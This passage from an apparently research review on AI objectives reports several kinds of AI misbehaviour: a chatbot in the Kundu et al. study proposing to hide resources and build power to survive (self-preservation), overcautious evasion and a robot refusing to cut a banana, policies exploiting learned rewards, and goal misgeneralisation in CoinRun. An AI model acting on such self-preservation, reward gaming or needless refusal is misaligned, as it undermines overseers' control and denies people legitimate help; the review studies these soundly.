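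The benefit shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability e in either case, the value of waiting is 1.8 − 2.8e. Once e is more than about 36%, the controller does better by ignoring them. It therefore needs a good model of human error, which it can't get from behaviour alone. If someone leaves a window open while the heating is on, they may want fresh air or may have forgotten to close it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that separating a person's goals from their errors requires assumptions beyond the observed behaviour, and that a preference for the simplest explanation isn't enough.

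Small errors are less of a problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, both extend their guarantees to imperfect demonstrators by adding an error term for how far the demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. These extended guarantees offer little reassurance when people make large, systematic mistakes. As in inverse reward design, the machine's list of possible objectives must also include one close to the correct objective. Otherwise the machine may settle on a wrong objective with high confidence and not wait.

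Another objection is the amount of computation required. The machine has to plan for many possible objectives, as in inverse reward design, and also for how each action would change what it learns. Ten features with ten possible weights each already give ten billion combinations. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made progress on this by combining planning with a neural network that predicts a person's actions and rewards. Its assistant helped people build structures in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Exact calculation therefore isn't always necessary, although a building game is much easier to simulate than most workplaces.

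### Judging robots from video

Most learned rewards cover a single task, so a new task requires new data from people. Researchers have recently tried to build general-purpose reward models. These are usually vision-language models (neural networks that process both images and text) that score how well a video of a robot matches a written instruction.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. Each model rated the robot's progress on its task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They also trained two models of their own. Their data contained mostly successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed.

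The best model, RoboReward 8B, was wrong by 0.67 points on average, and the worst by 1.61. The researchers' own models had an advantage because their training data came from the same sources as the test, although the task descriptions were different. Accuracy also varied greatly between settings. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had an average error of 0.28 on one group of examples and 1.37 on another, and RoboReward 8B's error reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot. The commercial models in the test date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

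The researchers then used these scores to improve a real robot's policy on two tasks that were not in the training data. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training on any of these rewards helped, but training on the more accurate model's rewards helped much more. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it.

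*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added comparisons by training a model both to estimate progress in a single video and to pick the better of two. Comparisons make failed attempts useful, since nobody has to decide whether a robot that dropped a cup was 30% or 60% finished. The training data included over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and other sources, such as human videos.

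The main test used 976 new recordings collected at three institutions. It measured how well the scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, and a version of it trained without comparisons or failed attempts scored 0.31. RoboReward's smaller model scored 0.50, though its five-point scale probably produces more ties, which lower this measure.

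Training with Robometer's scores also improved a policy on a real robot arm, raising success on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Training with scores from RoboReward's smaller model reached 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving the maximum score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object.

These models also depend on the wording of the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that a vision-language model can give the same recording contradictory scores when the instruction is paraphrased. The problem is presumably worse for abstract principles, because they can be phrased in so many ways.

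### When training exploits the learned reward

Goodhart's law applies to learned rewards as much as to written ones. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on scores from a vision-language model that had been prompted but not trained for the task. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task because the model repeatedly classified failures as successes. *VLAW* (2026) partly addresses this problem by counting an attempt as a success only if its model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes in a check of 40 attempts.

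An exploited reward is harder to notice when the policy really is improving. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They used Robometer's scores for some and the simulator's record of the true result for others. They then tested the policies in simulation and on a real robot:

| Reward used in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: right drawer | Real robot: wrong drawer |
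|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True result | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer scored a success above a failure only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The success rate alone would still have suggested that Robometer was working, and its overall accuracy also looked good, at about 85% for a success and a failure chosen at random. RoboReward 8B led to the same kind of failure.

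Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for training that raises the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point π₀. The best policy then produces each trajectory τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β)

Under light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, training would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer attempts would therefore become more common even though the reward model scored successes slightly higher.

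The rule suggests a check before training, in which the designer runs the starting policy, labels the results, and compares the average score for each label. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and the researchers predicted that Robometer would cause problems in one of three arrangements. The rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training.

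They also found a fix for simulated training. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, redraws the scene, and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 16% of simulated attempts and the right one in 31%, about the same as policies trained on the true result. A real workshop can't be reset like this, but policies trained with the fix in simulation also did well on the real robot.

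These results qualify the correlation that Lee and colleagues found. Average accuracy may predict how much a policy improves, but it can hide a particular error that training then makes more common.

### Putting a learned reward back into words

The instruction "open the middle drawer" is readable, but the reward model that applies it is a neural network with billions of parameters. Reading those parameters would not have revealed that Robometer's reward depends little on which drawer the instruction names. Reward models for language models have the same problem. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models trained on millions of human judgements can learn unintended biases, such as a preference for flattery. Their method, ARGO, turns a reward model into a readable scoring guide.

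Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to break a learned reward r into a few objectives stated in words:

r ≈ w₁ × objective 1 + w₂ × objective 2 + …

The Obj-Disco method compares a language model's answers at several stages of training. It looks for prompts where the objectives found so far explain the reward poorly, and has another language model propose missing objectives. It keeps the proposal that reduces the error most, provided that other language models can score that objective consistently and it follows a predictable trend during training. The process then repeats.

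In one example, researchers used Obj-Disco to analyse a reward model that was meant to encourage helpfulness. It found objectives for more specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08), which a designer would want to know about. Across 34 attempts, the method found a misaligned objective in 58.8%, so an auditor who ran it once would still miss the problem about two times in five. The best alternative, a list of 15 objectives that people had prepared in advance, found one in 44.1%.

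Chen and colleagues also report that Obj-Disco captures over 90% of a reward model's behaviour. To measure this, they train one language model on the discovered objectives and another on the original reward. They then score both under the original reward and divide the first score by the second. The ratio doesn't subtract the score from before training. If a model scored 9 before training and 10 after training on the original reward, objectives that changed nothing would still achieve 90%. The comparison with simpler methods is more informative. Obj-Disco often beat them, but one of them sometimes came close.

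Its explanations were also hard for people to use. Participants who were shown example answers and asked which of four objectives the answers illustrated were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An objective in plain words is of limited use to an auditor who can't recognise it in the system's behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested only language models. A robot version would need a reliable judge of video, which the drawer experiments show is hard to build.

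Designers can avoid some of this work by starting with readable terms and learning only their weights from people's comparisons. A language model can write the terms, and because there are few weights, fitting them is a much smaller problem than training a network. But as with Eureka's reward programs, the learned objective can use only the quantities that its terms include.

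## Do general principles carry over better than specific rules?

A language model can judge behaviour against a principle written in plain words, so nobody has to translate the principle into measurable quantities first. Researchers can also compare general principles with specific rules directly, by swapping one for the other and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The clearest comparison so far used chatbots.

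### From a principle to a reward

It comes from the AI company Anthropic. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, turned principles into rewards in five steps:

1. A language model writes questions that test for some behaviour, such as expressing a desire for power.
2. A partly trained chatbot gives two answers to each question.
3. Another language model, the feedback model, reads the question, both answers and one principle, and chooses the better answer.
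4. A preference model learns to score answers in a way that matches these choices.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

The labels from step 3 are probabilities, so the reward partly reflects how sure the feedback model was about applying the principle. Suppose the feedback model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over words that aren't valid choices. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of 3 to 1 mean that A should score ln 3, or about 1.1, more than B. If the feedback model were almost undecided, at 0.52 to 0.48, the gap would be only 0.08.

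After step 3, the preference model receives only a question and an answer, and the finished chatbot receives only the question. Neither receives the principle, so whether it carries over to new cases depends on what these models learn from the labels.

### Changing only the principle

Kundu and colleagues chose five traits to discourage: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, insistence on having an identity, and a taste for risk. For the specific version, they wrote four principles about each trait. The general version, which they summarise as "do what's best for humanity", consisted of nine sentences. One was a question about which response was less risky for humanity in the long run. In both versions, the feedback model received one randomly chosen principle for each comparison.

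In the cleanest comparison, two preference models learned from the same questions and the same pairs of answers, and only the principles behind the labels differed. A third also used the general principles, but its 97,706 questions covered a wider range of traits. The researchers tested all three on nine sets of questions about the original traits and close relatives, such as wanting to keep one's options open. They also used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one:

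| Principles | Training questions | Nine trait tests | General harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | The five traits | Best on average | Worst of the three |
| General | The five traits | Close behind | Better |
| General | Many traits | Close behind | Best |

The general principles did worst on insistence on identity, where they led to the right choice nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity.

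On general harmlessness, the third preference model beat one trained on people's own judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. With the specific principles, larger preference models were better at recognising the five traits but worse at recognising ordinary harmful answers. General principles therefore carried over better to unlisted harms, although specific ones worked slightly better for the listed harms. The broader questions also helped, so the wording of the principles doesn't explain the whole advantage.

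The general principles were less general than their summary suggests. Two of the nine explicitly contrast humanity's good with the AI system's own interests, which is a strong hint about self-preservation and power. The experiment therefore does not show that a model could have worked out the same standards from "do what's best for humanity" alone.

On the trait tests, the general principles worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters, although smaller ones learned to recognise harmlessness fairly well. But a feedback model with 175 billion parameters had produced the labels for every preference model, so the finding is about how large a model must be to learn from such labels and doesn't show how large it must be to interpret the principle.

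Kundu and colleagues then trained a chatbot on the general principles and people's judgements of helpfulness. It was as helpful as a chatbot trained on an earlier, longer list of principles about ordinary harms, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. In one test, the researchers asked both chatbots what they would do if people might take away something essential to their survival. The chatbot trained on the longer list suggested hiding it and building its own power as a deterrent, while the one trained on the general principles replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

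Here, a general principle seems to have covered something that a list missed. However, the two chatbots' preference models were also trained on different questions, and the general-principle model's questions were about traits like these. No chatbot in the experiment was trained with the specific trait principles, so only the preference models allow a clean comparison.

Without the helpfulness data, the chatbot trained on the general principles became evasive after about 250 steps. By the end, crowdworkers, who had instructions to penalise evasion, rated it less harmless than the others, but it came out as the most harmless on an automatic measure of harmfulness. Similarly, an office heating controller judged only on energy use would get a perfect score by leaving the heater off.

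Evasion also makes the results on power and survival harder to interpret. Both chatbots trained on the general principles answered "no" to almost every question about whether they would make a given statement, even when the statement favoured welcoming immigrants. Some of their apparent lack of ambition may therefore come from a habit of disclaiming opinions. Kundu and colleagues conclude that these yes-or-no tests are not very useful for such models.

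### Abstract principles and small models

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a much smaller interpreter, Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 185 principles, one at a time, and had it choose between two answers in each of 1,800 conversations where people had already chosen. Its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average.

For conversations about helpfulness, one of the broadest principles, choosing "the response that provides the better answer", performed best, with 68.5% agreement. Rules about medical and financial advice were among the worst overall, at 51.3%, probably because most of the conversations had nothing to do with medicine or money, so the rules gave the model no reason to prefer either answer. The same rules could still be excellent for the few conversations they cover.

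Principles worded to describe what a good answer contains had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than principles about what to avoid. If a negative principle matched people's choices 55% of the time, a comparable positive one would match them about 61% of the time. Principles about actions matched very slightly better than principles about character.

Training produced a different pattern. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a version of the model on conversations about avoiding harm, using 58 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For each principle, another copy of Llama-3-8B then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from:

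| Principle | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 63% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62% |
| Respect for human rights | 34% |
| Friendly response | 26% |
| Humanity first | 25% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23% |
| Average of all 58 | 46% |

Training on the principles made the model follow them slightly less well on average, according to this judge's scores. Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that specific prohibitions are easier for models than abstract, positive aims. Ethical sensitivity, the principle with the lowest score, doesn't fit this neatly because it is also phrased negatively. Another possible explanation is that the training made the model more cautious. A cautious model would score higher on medical advice and lower on friendliness, and a small judge might also score a refusal as failing to put humanity first. Separate safety tests support part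 of this explanation, since the trained model resisted misuse in 70% of cases, up from 49%.

A shorter constitution worked about as well. A model trained on 15 of the 58 principles resisted misuse in 69% of cases, and it did better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (68% compared with 58%). The 15 included both abstract and concrete principles, so the result supports removing redundant principles more than making principles more general.

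The poor scores on abstract principles are compatible with the results of Kundu and colleagues, who used a far larger feedback model, because abstract principles require more interpretation by the model. Parameter counts from different years are not comparable, though, and a current model with 8 billion parameters might perform better.

### Robot constitutions

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) applied constitutions to robots at Google DeepMind. They included the constitution in a vision-language model's prompt for every decision, so the principles are still present when the system meets a new situation.

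The ASIMOV benchmark is named after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics begin with a ban on harming people. It contains edited photographs from robots, scenarios based on injury reports from US hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway, and the model must judge an instruction to leave without putting up warning signs. People labelled 1,140 of the test instructions as desirable or undesirable.

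The researchers also had AI models write constitutions. One model proposed a dangerous addition to an ordinary photograph, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it in. The first model then wrote possible instructions for the robot and a rule to prevent the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A merging step combined thousands of rules and left out those that repeated or contradicted others.

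In a further step, called auto-amending, a language model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each instruction, the model decided whether it violated the constitution, and the researchers measured how often this verdict matched people's labels. They did this once normally and once in an adversary mode, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution strictly. A selection of the results:

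| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
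| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the length of the constitution made little difference. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" led to 86.3% agreement, almost as much as the longest constitution in the table. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that such results may reflect the underlying model's own judgement more than the constitution's content. Agreement was already 83.6% with no constitution, although the model was then asked a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable.

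Long constitutions had an advantage in adversary mode. A model with inverted values can follow "Do no harm" and still approve harmful instructions, because it has the wrong idea of harm. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" is much harder to misapply in this way, since the model can decide whether a robot is outside a fence without judging what is good or bad. The constitution with the best average agreement, 84.3%, performed well in both modes.

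Length is a poor measure of specificity. Sermanet and colleagues report that amending made rules both longer and more general, so the best constitution was not simply the most specific one. Amending raised the score of the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, with about two-thirds of the gain coming from adversary mode. The same process lowered the Three Laws' score from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds, so adding detail evidently helps only if the details are good.

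Adversary mode is also a mild form of compromise, because the prompt still tells the model to obey its constitution. It tests whether the rules contain enough information to guide a model that has bad values but is still obedient. Adding more rules would not help if the model ignored them.

Specific rules also caused mistakes. In a live test over a video call, the model rejected cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. Another generated rule required the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would make most robots useless. People have to remove such rules by hand, and few would read 300,000 characters to find them.

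### What training on one value does to others

A principle can also affect behaviour it doesn't mention. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these effects for values from Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave. Earlier researchers had split the constitution into 211 points. Liu and colleagues kept 66 that were concrete enough to test in a single reply, such as not telling white lies.

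They trained four language models on one value at a time, using two training methods and 49 of the values. They then tested each trained model on all 66 values, in scenarios where two values recommended different actions. If a is how often the original model sided with a value and a′ is how often the trained one did, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise

If the rate at which a model sides with honesty rises from 60% to 80%, it has closed half the remaining gap to 100%, so G is 0.5. If the rate instead falls from 60% to 30%, G is −0.5.

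Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The simplest method used a text-similarity model to compare the written descriptions of two values, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual effects. The best methods compared the language model's internal activations on examples of behaviour for and against each value, and reached 0.45. Methods of this kind could reach at most about 0.89, because they assume that value A affects value B as much as B affects A.

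Even the best prediction was therefore far from complete. The low figure for descriptions is a reason to doubt that a readable principle makes training predictable. Two principles can sound unrelated, yet training a model on one can change its behaviour on the other. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them flatter people more and make more mistakes, although being warm does not imply being inaccurate.

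The 0.05 does not measure how well people could predict the effects. An attentive reader might have guessed that a warmer model would hesitate to contradict its users, which a comparison of two short texts would miss. Examples also helped without access to the model's internals. The same text-similarity model made substantially better predictions when applied to examples of behaviour instead of descriptions. Reading sample answers may therefore be a better way to audit a principle than reading the principle.

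In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then checked whether the model returned to its values after a reply that violated them was inserted into a conversation. Sets whose values had similar internal representations held up better, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions gave a correlation of only 0.12, which could easily be chance.

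These experiments do not compare general principles with specific rules, because the selection process removed most of the extremes. It left out instructions to weigh priorities because they are too general to test in one reply. It also left out absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping with biological weapons, because models refuse to produce examples of breaking them. The results still suggest a hypothesis. If a set of values holds up better when a model represents the values as similar, a general principle might help by giving many specific behaviours something in common. Testing this would require adding such a principle to the set and retraining the model.

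### Rules, standards and who interprets them

Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards. "Do not exceed 50 km/h" is a rule, while "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. A lawmaker who writes the rule decides in advance what speed is safe on every road and in all weather. Under the standard, the driver decides at the time, and a judge who has the facts of the case may review that decision afterwards.

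The experiments fit into the same scheme:

| Objective | Who decides what the aim requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | The lawmaker | Before anyone drives |
| Safe speed | The driver, then a judge | During and after the journey |
| Kundu and colleagues' specific principles | Mostly the researchers | Before training |
| Kundu and colleagues' general principles | The feedback model | During training |
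| Long, specific robot constitution | Mostly whoever wrote the rules | Before use |
| Short robot constitution | The model that checks instructions | At every instruction |

A rule fails when its author did not foresee the situation, and a standard fails when its interpreter judges badly. Which failure is worse depends on how familiar the situations are. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 99% of foreseen situations and 50% of unforeseen ones, while an interpreter with a standard is right 90% of the time in both. If a share q of situations is foreseen, the rule is better when

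0.99q + 0.5(1 − q) > 0.9

which means when q is above about 82%. If something compromises the interpreter and its accuracy drops to 60%, the rule is better whenever q is above about 20%. This is roughly the pattern in the ASIMOV results, where short constitutions did well with a sound model and badly with one whose values had been inverted.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI models face the same problem of deciding cases that the people who wrote their instructions did not predict. He quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who named "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" as two handicaps in regulating the future. The designer of the office controller has both. The designer did not know that anyone would sleep in the building, which is ignorance of fact. Once told, the designer still has to decide how much heating a sleeping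 person's comfort is worth, and the original aim doesn't settle that.

In law, precedent gradually makes standards more definite. A judge applies the standard to a case and gives reasons, and later judges have to take the decision into account. For example, a German court turned part of a standard into a rule when it decided what "substantially higher" speed means for an overtaking lorry. Caputo compares precedent to an AI model's training data, since both constrain later decisions. The comparison is weaker when the model doesn't give reasons as a judge does. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments with general principles, the feedback model produced only a pair of probabilities for each case, so nobody can check why it rated one answer as better for humanity. They call this a potentially huge problem, because the model's interpretation will depend on its training data and is likely to vary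 with culture, language and era.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution contains both absolute prohibitions and instructions that call for judgement. The distinction between rules and standards is one way to justify this mixture. A fixed rule suits requests for help with a biological weapon, because they are easy to foresee, a single mistake could be disastrous, and the person asking has every reason to try to persuade the model to make an exception. How bluntly to criticise someone's first novel depends on details that nobody could list in advance, so a standard that leaves room for judgement is more suitable.

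### From judgements to physical control

In the ASIMOV tests, the model only judged instructions; no robot carried them out. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, but they did not build it. Their closest test used seven driving situations from earlier research, in which an attacker had tricked a robot's main model into issuing a dangerous command, such as ignoring a stop sign. A second model then looked at the images and checked the command. It judged five of the seven correctly without a constitution, and all seven with some constitutions. It also judged all seven correctly without a constitution when it was prompted to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of the constitution from that of a careful prompt.

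Judging whether an instruction is acceptable also leaves out most of what a controller does. "Cut the banana" may be acceptable, but the robot can still hurt someone if the knife slips. If the robot's grip weakens or the floor becomes slippery, the danger increases but the instruction is still judged acceptable. The constitution results are therefore evidence about which tasks a robot should accept, but provide almost no evidence about how it should move or whether its movements remain safe under new dynamics.

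Speed is another obstacle. Sermanet and colleagues warn that a constitution of 300,000 characters could take too long to process at each decision. An office controller that updates its plan once an hour would have time to process it. A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, so a constitution could only influence it through a higher-level supervisor or earlier training.

Kundu and colleagues' method could provide that training if the feedback model compared recordings of movements instead of written answers. But this would be harder, because judging a controller's action requires predicting what it will lead to. A chatbot's answer is itself the behaviour being judged, and the model can read all of it. Whether letting an empty office cool to 16 °C is sensible or inconsiderate depends on when people come back and how quickly the building warms up. A general principle would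 leave these predictions to the model, whereas someone writing a specific rule could work some of them out in advance. Current models that judge robot videos also make more basic mistakes, such as rewarding a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

A direct test would train two robot policies on the same pairs of recordings, one labelled according to a general principle and the other according to specific rules. It would then increase the robot's load, introduce hazards that neither set of labels covered, and have people evaluate the results. None of these four experimental studies ran such a test. Their results make it plausible that the policy trained on a general principle would handle new hazards better, provided that the judge applying the principle was capable enough, but they give no reason to expect either policy to cope better with the heavier load.

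## Does the trained controller pursue the objective it was given?

The heating policy that followed the clock instead of the occupancy sensor was an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which the written objective can be correct but the policy learns a different one.

### Two objectives that fit the same training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally. Let U be the objective used in training and Ũ a different one. Suppose that two conditions hold:

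- In every training situation, U and Ũ have the same optimal policies.
- In some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly under U.

If training guarantees only that an agent is capable and behaves optimally for U in the training situations, the resulting agent may pursue Ũ instead. The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ well in every situation. Its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, so it meets the guarantee, and it fails only in situations where the two objectives require different behaviour. The result shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. It holds whatever U measures, so it applies to both narrow and abstract objectives.

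An agent that stops working in a new situation has a different problem from one that competently pursues the wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. During training, a partner bot often demonstrated the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still navigated skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot and collected one penalty after another, when doing nothing would have scored about zero. The reward had never included following the partner, and the agent could observe its penalties.

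The clear examples mostly involve narrow objectives like this one. For an abstract objective, Shah and colleagues offer only a possible example, InstructGPT, a language model that was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. If its training included few harmful questions, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who gave the feedback had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. These explanations are harder to tell apart when the objective is abstract, because nobody can check the feedback against a meter.

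### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments use CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on new levels. The character starts on the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin, so the objective is very simple and easy to understand.

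In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location. A further test by Langosco and colleagues suggests a slightly different goal. When they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Training also used a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so one correct reward had produced two different mistakes in the same system.

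The training levels already varied in layout and difficulty, so the agents learned to handle obstacles, but this variation gave no evidence about whether the goal was the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. The share needed differs between tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studied a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels with the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough.

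Another approach is to keep several possible objectives and find out which is right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used *CoinRun* to test a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. After normal training, their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For the other, a person looked at a typical image for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis.

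| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that moves and jumps right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The fixed rule shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. Standard training beat it by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps just because the trained agent avoided monsters better, while a single answer from a person raised the margin to 16.2 points. But the comparison favours the company's method, because its best agent also trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, while the standard agent trained on none. Armstrong and colleagues did not report a score for an agent trained on such levels with the real reward, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from a wrong goal. The method also needs examples of the new situation, so a designer could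 not have used it to identify misplaced coins as a problem before any appeared.

### Deep values and surface preferences

The same ambiguity arises when a language model infers what a person wants from past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by pairing a moral value with a superficial feature in those choices, then separating the two. Suppose a user always chooses a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. Either the value or the tone could explain every choice. The model must then predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair.

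The generalisation rate is the share of test questions on which the model's prediction follows the value instead of the surface feature. The nine models tested averaged 0.30, and all were below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, which makes sense because each new example contains the same ambiguity. Larger models did slightly worse overall, but not consistently. In five comparisons of models from the same family, the smaller model had the higher rate in three, and the average difference was 0.07.

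The examples support both answers equally, and some users may care most about formality, so a rate of 0.30 doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. The three studies that validated the benchmark with people didn't include this task, so nobody knows whether people would score higher.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues removed the ambiguity by explicitly telling the models to generalise the deep value, the average rose only to 0.33. Without that instruction, asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so much of the difficulty seems to be in working out which value connects a set of choices. The newest model tested dates from April 2025, and later ones may do better. Because the examples were in the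 prompt, the benchmark measures what existing models infer from examples, not what further training on such choices would produce.

Shah and colleagues found an earlier case of examples overriding an instruction. Their prompt gave the language model Gopher ten worked sums, each with two unknown numbers that it had to ask about, and an instruction to answer once it knew all the values. When given 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?" first, although the sum had no unknowns.

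### Is a simple objective easier to learn?

A common argument for simple objectives is that learning algorithms favour simple rules, so they should learn a simple objective correctly more often. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a mathematical account of this preference. For an idealised learner that has seen n episodes, they derive a score for each candidate policy, which is approximately

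nG + λ ln n

Here G is the policy's average regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The complexity λ is lower if a wider range of network settings produces nearly the same result. The learner favours the policy with the lowest score. A simple but worse policy can therefore win at first, and a better but more complex one overtakes it when

n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

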